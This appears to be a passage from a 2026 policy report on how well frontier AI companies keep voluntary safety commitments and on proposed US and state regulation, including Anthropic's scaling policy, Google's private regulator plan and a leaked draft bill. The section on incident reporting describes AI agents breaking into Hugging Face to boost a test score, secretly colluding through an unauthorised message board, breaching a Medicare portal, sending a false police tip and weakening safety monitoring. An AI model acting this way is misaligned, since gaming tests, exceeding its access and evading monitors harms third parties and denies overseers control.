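| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
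| Test its models for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, information it also uses to sell them. Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

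A missing document doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies did not make models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

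The study provides little evidence about whether the promises changed anything. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the members were also larger developers that already had more reason to do these things. Companies that signed in the first round also did better than those in the second. Wang and her co-authors suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, the promises mostly described what these companies were already doing. The researchers recommend that companies report on each promise, for example six months after signing, and say whether they acted differently because of it.

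### Grades for safety practices

The newest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got above a D+ in the section on preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity.

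Unlike a pollution figure, these grades depend on the panel's judgement. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its views affect some of the indicators. Of the ten indicators on information sharing, one is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a public statement about superintelligence in October 2025. A company could be careful with its models and still lose marks on both.

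The direction of change may be more informative, because most of the indicators stayed the same. Of the eight companies the institute also graded in winter 2025, four got a lower grade this time (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) and only Meta got a higher one. The panel also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that they did this before governments had replaced the promises with anything durable.

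### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise is the easiest to track because the company publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and a log of the changes. It had issued nine versions by July 2026, less than three years after the first (Anthropic, 2026).

The original policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. PC Gamer quotes the most important rule, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its ability to make them safe. This commitment was fairly specific, and keeping it could have been very expensive.

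In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves some credit for reporting them, but part of its solution was to relax the rule by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which it argued would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

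In May 2025, Anthropic first put its stricter safeguards into use. That month, it also amended a footnote so that the security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a government's influence. Anthropic called this a minor revision, though employees with access to the model weights are among the more obvious people who might steal them.

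The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0. The table draws on Anthropic's own log and on *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, in which Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies.

| Promise | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Implied, with an exception if rivals were less careful | Removed, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause | Dropped |
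| Protect future models from theft by governments | Part of the plan for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry | Weakened |
| Keep current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required whatever rivals do | Kept |
| Publish an assessment of the overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months | Added |
| Let outsiders review that assessment | No regular report to review | Required in narrow circumstances; since April, a trust that oversees Anthropic can also request it | Added, then strengthened |

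Anthropic's explanation rests partly on the familiar argument that a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. But Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons related to the rules themselves. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available by the end. Anthropic also said that no single company could provide the strongest protection against theft, and cited a RAND report that calls it "currently not possible".

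The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model had not crossed a danger threshold, since crossing one could force it to pause. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but came to think that admitting the limits was better than retaining a promise Anthropic would not honour. They were less worried than others about losing the promise to pause, partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely and partly because the exception for careless rivals had always made the promise conditional.

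That defence weakens the case for the earlier promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. Others can reply that the exception was always in a footnote. But if experts already thought a pause unlikely, anyone who relied on the promise, such as a lawmaker deciding whether a law was urgent, was relying on something much weaker than it appeared.

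The policy had some effect while the promise lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better software for blocking requests about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in total that have followed Anthropic. Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This evidence is a company's account of its own success, but the policies that other companies copied are public. Companies could copy a retreat just as easily, and Williams and Freund fear this may happen with the promise to pause.

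Anthropic has replaced some of its firm promises with public goals that it grades itself on. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, a system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on 6 October. The goal was specific and probably took real effort to meet, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

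### How quickly companies report incidents

In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, which gave the two companies a reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI was quick to report its most serious case. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and the attack was public before the end of the month. But the first account left out that the agents had been secretly cooperating, which emerged in August, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

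Two less dramatic cases took longer to reach the people affected:

| Incident | When it happened | When the affected organisation learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders | July 2026 | About two months later |

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister considered the incident's direct effects minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable". The Philadelphia police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. According to Fortune, the police also called the delay "unacceptable".

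Anthropic was perhaps a month faster, but one case from each company is not enough to say which is more open. The delays also include the time before each company noticed what its agent had done. Readers therefore can't tell from the dates in the table whether a two-month delay reflects poor monitoring or a company withholding what it already knew.

Counting disclosures doesn't settle how well voluntary commitments have held up either. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and in October it described further unintended actions on real websites. OpenAI's longer list could mean that its agents behave worse, that the company looks harder for incidents, or that it counts smaller ones.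 If the public treats a long list as proof of carelessness, companies will learn to disclose fewer incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they took the incidents seriously, and both restricted their own work in response. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In October, OpenAI also disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and admitted, at some risk to its reputation, that it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic called the impact of its models' actions on real websites minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

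Neither company had promised these particular measures in advance, so outsiders could not predict them or know how long they would last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this objection to an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that it was a good first step, but the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

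### What the August risk report understated

Anthropic's risk reports were meant to compensate for some of what the company gave up in February. In them, Anthropic publicly discloses how dangerous it thinks its models are, including models it uses only internally. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from August is therefore a good test of the new approach.

One danger that Anthropic's voluntary commitments cover is that AI will speed up AI research, leaving people less time to notice and fix problems. In April, Anthropic defined its threshold for this danger as AI doubling the overall rate of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. By August, it had revised the threshold again.

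METR reviewed the August report and said in November that the report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. In a separate assessment using internal data, METR estimated that by October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

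The October estimate does not by itself show what was true in August, and it uses a different baseline from the April threshold. But it is close enough to a doubling that the report's understatement matters, because the trend was approaching one of the company's own limits.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", and did not concede that current models had already crossed the threshold. It also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That fear is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers must trust METR about the most important part of the evidence.

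Meeting the threshold also has milder consequences than it once might have. Before February, Anthropic had promised that once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, the company would write a case showing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that lower threshold. At the remaining one, Anthropic promised only to pursue the relevant goals on its own list.

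Still, the public knows about the understatement because Anthropic let METR see internal data, a check that Responsible Care lacked in its early years. Other developers may soon have to allow something similar. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### A delay of six weeks

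Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, was moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

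This is close to the old policy's requirement to wait until the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February, then did much the same thing voluntarily in November. Evidently, a company that drops a promise to pause may still hold back. But Anthropic alone decided when to stop, and it can resume whenever it chooses.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could use up nearly half that lead. Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have been reacting to the rest of the announcement, or thought that six weeks would do the company very little harm.

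It is also hard to know how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one person asked whether the company might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly an employee's access, and they could presumably settle the question.

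Even if the delay is entirely real, it may not slow AI down much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Using its model, the group estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so much shorter than the delay because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments with existing models and apply whatever they learn to the postponed model.

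Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project thinks this would achieve more than the training delay if the company kept it up. In its model, the wait postpones the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This estimate also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it doesn't independently confirm the project's results.

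Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the inadequacy of Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait "very nearly makes me speechless". Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

The estimates measure when dangerous capabilities arrive, but Anthropic's stated aim was to make its next model safer. If the six weeks prevented a theft of the weights, they would be worth far more than three days. That benefit is much harder to measure because a prevented theft leaves no evidence.

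How much restraint is enough depends on how long it would take to make AI safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Lifland thinks that getting the risks that low would take many years of slower progress, which no company or country could manage alone. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

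## The regulation companies ask for

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a wait, and Amodei wants the law to impose a longer one on every frontier developer. Senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". But a company can support regulation in general and still oppose most of the rules lawmakers propose. How much a company's plan would constrain it depends on who evaluates the models, who can block one, what the public sees, who is liable for harm, and whether federal law overrides state law.

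### Google's private regulator

In its June 2026 paper, Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), a private, industry-funded body that would write and enforce rules for frontier AI. A federal agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise the FARO and have the final veto. Google expects a FARO to move faster than a government agency and to pay well enough to hire AI experts.

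A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, that could mean any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Google considers this a poor measure of danger and wants to replace it promptly with a test of what a model can do, such as whether it gives real help with a cyberattack or expert help with making a biological weapon. This test would cover a small company that developed a dangerous model with little computation, but not a company whose huge model had no dangerous abilities.

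The FARO would have few standards of its own at first. Each company would publish a safety framework, and private auditors would check once a year that the company had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Auditors would test the models themselves only after the FARO had agreed on shared benchmarks.

In the first stage, auditors would hold companies to rules the companies had written. Anthropic's record shows that such audits might reveal little. Auditors in 2024 would have caught its late round of tests, but once the company had doubled the interval between tests, the same delay would have complied with its rules. Auditors would not have assessed in either case whether the longer interval was safe.

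Google also wants to limit the audits in three ways. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, let companies respond to the findings before the report was final, and send the final report to the FARO in confidence. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of security weaknesses would help attackers. But the public might never learn that a company had failed. For example, METR's finding that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration could have remained confidential.

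The audits may not even be compulsory. Google's paper describes a body with binding rules, but Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, said when introducing the plan that the FARO would verify "voluntary audits".

For everyday uses of AI, the same paper supports "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions". This fits Google's earlier view that review makes sense in some cases, though Google had also warned regulators against relying on it too much. But the paper doesn't define "meaningful" or specify which employment decisions are critical, so oversight might qualify even if a manager has 29 seconds to confirm each dismissal.

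### How close is it to FINRA?

The idea of copying FINRA, the regulator of American stockbrokers, spread quickly. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recalls proposing it in April, two months before Google adopted it. On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led standards body on the same model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy discuss his proposal in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Thomas says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants such a body.

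According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets daily for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who sell securities, and settles disputes. Google's version would have fewer duties and, at least on paper, less power.

| | FINRA | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 brokerages | Developers of frontier models |
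| Board | More public members than industry members | Both, in proportions Google does not give |
| Who checks | FINRA's own examiners | Private auditors |
| What the public sees | Disciplinary actions against firms and brokers | Companies' safety frameworks, but not audit reports |
| Heaviest penalty | A ban from the business | Not specified |
| Supervisor | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | An agency that Congress would choose |

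The number of members affects how independent the regulator can be. If 3,000 firms paid equally, each would provide about 0.03% of FINRA's income, so FINRA could expel one with little financial effect. The large firms pay more, but there are many of them. Expelling one of ten equal members would cut a FARO's income by a tenth. Those ten companies would also employ most of the people qualified to work for the FARO, and its staff might hope to return to them.

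Using private auditors adds another conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. Google names the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as one of its models, but Congress created that board in 2002 after accounting firms had approved the books of paying clients such as Enron. Another of Google's examples, the American Medical Association, hardly fits, because doctors can choose whether to join it and state medical boards decide who may practise.

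The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, raises a constitutional problem. American courts let a private body help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred the private regulator FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case. The government may be giving away public power if it supervises a private regulator loosely, but close supervision brings back the approvals and appeals that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

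Suppose the FARO ordered a company to withhold a model, and the supervising agency took 60 days to review the order. A mistaken order would set the company back two months in a fast race if it applied during the review, but a dangerous model would stay in use for that time if it didn't. Google's paper doesn't specify whether the order would apply during the review, or whether the FARO could issue one at all.

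### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

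Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft takes these numbers from California's law, where they define the dangers that companies must plan for, and uses them to define what the government must prove before it can act.

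Blocking a model would be hard, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety campaign group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

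Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. Hashim says a "capricious executive branch" has targeted the company, and an official who can halt any model can use that power to punish a company for its politics. But a court can still protect a company if the government halts a model at once and then has to justify the order to a judge within days. Anthropic's draft instead keeps the model available during the court proceedings.

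The evaluators are also a weak point. They could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The ban on payment by result would not prevent this. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year, and the evaluator expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that contract by 30 percentage points, the evaluator loses an expected $7.5 million, even though its fee for the report is fixed.

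The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. With those laws gone and the department unable to set standards, only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

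Anthropic replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying that congressional offices had asked what its policy framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because its ideas on slowing development were so new. He also called the wording on state law "not precise enough", according to Hashim, and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because a company that circulates a draft shows Congress what it would accept.

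Amodei went further in December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that he took responsibility for two errors: packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and writing the override of state law too broadly. He added that he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. That may well be true, but it is an odd defence, because the company had given the text to the people who write laws.

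### OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that readers can compare across companies, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate", or conditions on what the government buys. The institute objects that all of these depend on methods that don't exist yet. Congress could therefore pass the whole list and still have nothing to enforce. A procurement gate also can't stop the public from using a model that it stops an agency from buying.

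According to a Lawfare podcast, OpenAI's Altman has since called in the Financial Times for an international system modelled on the control of nuclear technology. The idea is compatible with the standards and capability limits that he and Brockman called for in November, but a lawmaker still could not tell which bill OpenAI would support.

Microsoft's and Meta's actions are a better guide to their positions on regulation than their general statements. Suleyman's call for regulation, for example, commits Microsoft to no particular rule. In 2025, Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for frontier models, while Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Meta later joined the voluntary White House accord. None of this settles who should be able to block one of their models, or who should pay if it causes harm.

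### The bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals for frontier AI that were before lawmakers in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can block a model | Overrides stronger state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Private auditors | Not specified | Not specified, but the federal government would lead |
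| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government, by refusing approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | No |

MONITOR and Anthropic's draft differ most on the burden of proof. Under MONITOR, a developer needs approval before it can release a model, so delay or doubt keeps the model off the market, while under Anthropic's draft it keeps the model on. Google and Green have the same disagreement about government software.

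FRONTIER would require the least of companies because it sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would require the most, since the models it covers would have to meet government standards and developers would be liable when a model did something unintended to a third party. If SAFE had applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would probably have had a claim against OpenAI. Google's paper proposes no such rule for frontier models.

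SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Google used nearly the same phrase about employment decisions, but SAFE would apply it to control of a whole research programme and require officials to specify the level. That could make the requirement harder to meet with a token reviewer. But if the people in charge of the research couldn't follow it, the requirement could also repeat the old mistake of relying on ineffective human oversight, on a larger scale.

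On 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen sent the Senate a letter with its minimum terms (ARI, 2026): binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Anthropic's draft fails the first and third conditions. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the third but not the first. SAFE comes closest, and its sponsors share the coalition's reasoning. Representative Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

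None of these proposals is law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that FRONTIER began in June as part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Members of both parties introduced a version on 23 July that was still meant to set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, but her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December. SAFE is a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, and most of it would take effect 18 months after it passed.

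Time is also short. Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### Rules already on the books

Companies already face some frontier AI laws, although New York's has not taken effect.

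| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Power to block a model | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
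| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise partly enforceable, although the company can still change it if it publishes its reasons. The first stage of Google's plan would add little to this except a federal body and a yearly audit whose results stay secret. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that how California chooses to apply the law matters well beyond the state.

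European fines can be far larger than SB 53's. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If such a company had a 25% chance of being caught, the expected fine for one violation would be at most $250,000, or 0.05% of $500 million. A company with $50 billion in worldwide turnover could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, or an expected fine of $375 million at the same chance of detection. By the logic of the two-company game, only the European fine is likely to change a company's behavior when carelessness is very profitable.

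The European rules are stronger than most of what the companies propose for the United States, because they already combine outside scrutiny, a power to demand that a model be withdrawn, and large fines. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models for only four months, so it is not yet clear whether it will use these powers.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because they can shape it to serve themselves. Suppose a rule lets five companies raise prices and earn an extra $1 billion a year. Each company gains $200 million and can afford a large team of lobbyists. The rule costs each of 330 million Americans about $3 a year, which is too little for almost anyone to write to Congress about.

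A regulator can be captured without being bribed. If it depends on companies for information, staff or money, it may come to see problems as they do. All three dependencies would be strong in frontier AI, where a few companies hold most of the knowledge. Federal supervision of a FARO would help only if the supervising agency had its own experts.

But a company's support for a rule isn't proof of capture. In the two-company game, both companies earn more if the law makes both careful, so even an entirely selfish company should want that law, and so should the public. Judging companies' motives requires looking at which rules they support and which they fight. There are three common interpretations of corporate support for regulation, and each predicts different lobbying.

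| Reading | What companies should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Support strict rules that cost them money, in the states as well as in Congress |
| Advantage over smaller rivals | Ask for licences and high fixed costs, and oppose exemptions for small developers |
| A bid for weaker or uniform rules | Support regulation in general, oppose strict bills, and ask Congress to override the states |

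### Sincere concern

Anthropic has the best record here, though much of the evidence is Amodei's own account, as reported by 凤凰网. In 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one it later passed. Amodei says the large AI companies hated it, and he expected a veto unless at least one of them stayed neutral. He drafted alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. The governor vetoed the bill anyway.

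Amodei says that after SB 53 became law in 2025, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing the Illinois law. It also paid to oppose Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict AI laws. This is much more than a company would need to do if it only wanted a good reputation.

One of the amendments Anthropic asked for in 2024 removed one of the bill's strongest powers, which would have let the state sue over careless safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Anthropic argued that the change would make the bill more workable, and it may have improved the chance of passage, but the bill still failed. Bullock's criticism, which prompted Amodei's account, was that Anthropic's leaders have always spoken sensibly about safety laws, and that people should now judge the company by what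 it does.

### Advantage over smaller rivals

The evidence is mostly against the simple form of the most common accusation, that companies ask for regulation in order to burden start-ups. Google's plan, SB 53 and the original FRONTIER Act all target developers of the most advanced models and exempt small companies from most or all of the duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, defended it because it covered "only the handful of companies" at the frontier. Companies that wanted to burden start-ups would presumably ask for lower thresholds.

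The accusation is stronger when it is about open models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese article reports that critics accuse Amodei of seeking strict rules to hold back open models that compete with Anthropic's. Some rules would hurt open developers more than closed ones, because open developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Requiring a licence before release would be an obvious way to hold open models back.

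But Anthropic's leaked draft contains no such licence. It would have made it harder for the government to block any model, including a rival's open model, which is evidence against the claim that Anthropic's main aim was to keep competitors off the market. Google's proposal to replace the computing threshold with a test of abilities fits the accusation slightly better, since the test would cover rivals that reach the frontier with less computing power. But it would also cover models that are as dangerous as Google's, which is a good reason for the change.

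### Weaker or uniform rules

The companies' detailed proposals fit this reading best. Anthropic's draft would have replaced three state laws with a federal system that could not set standards. Google wants the federal government to lead, with industry representatives on the regulator's board and confidential audits. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Brockman, who with Altman now asks for limits on AI's capabilities, helped finance Leading the Future in 2025. Meta set up its own political fund that year to support industry-friendly state candidates.

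A more innocent explanation for part of this is that Anthropic's draft may have copied what seemed able to pass. Until the autumn, it looked as though any federal bill would have to override state law. LawAI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept this before he persuaded Trahan, who was worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. But that doesn't explain why the draft went further than FRONTIER by restricting state courts and making evaluators accountable to nobody.

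A company can also want uniform rules without wanting weak ones. A developer that has to report the same incident to several states on different deadlines has a fair complaint, and Congress could resolve it by applying the shortest deadline nationwide. A company that only wanted uniformity would accept a national law at least as strict as the strictest state's. Anthropic's draft did not propose such a law, and Google's plan leaves open whether the national law would be that strict. However, Google has supported state laws on safety frameworks, which a company determined to avoid every state rule would not have done.

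The three readings can also be true of different people at the same company, though lawmakers receive the same text whichever are true. Amodei may be sincere about strong laws while Anthropic's lobbyists try to protect the company from a government they distrust. His admission that he hadn't read the draft makes this more believable.

Anthropic's response to the new bills will make it easier to tell whether its October draft was a mistake, as Amodei says. He has promised to lobby in person over the coming months, though *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports little enthusiasm outside Anthropic for his latest proposals. If Anthropic supports government evaluators and an emergency power to halt its own models, the draft will look like a mistake. If it again asks for a court to decide first and for federal law to replace the states' laws, the draft was probably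 a fair statement of what it wants.

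## Social scientists and ethicists in setting the rules

The bills before Congress would give officials and auditors more say over AI companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would also involve social scientists, ethicists and philosophers. Discussing how to align AI systems with human values on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023, he said that the "development" of such systems needs them as well as engineers, according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*. He added that society has to work these questions out and "It's not for a company to decide."

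Fox Business reported that Pichai wanted regulations that "align with human values, including morality", although he had used those words about AI systems. It also moved the sentence about companies to the front, which made it sound as if the experts should decide instead. Fortune (2023) kept the original order.

According to CBS News' *The AI revolution*, Pichai wanted regulation, laws against abuse and international treaties. He did not say that ethicists should write them, though it is easy to see why someone might think he did. A company can hire a philosopher to help design a chatbot and still make every decision itself, and a parliament can regulate chatbots without consulting one. Experts might be useful in designing chatbots but not in regulating them, or the reverse.

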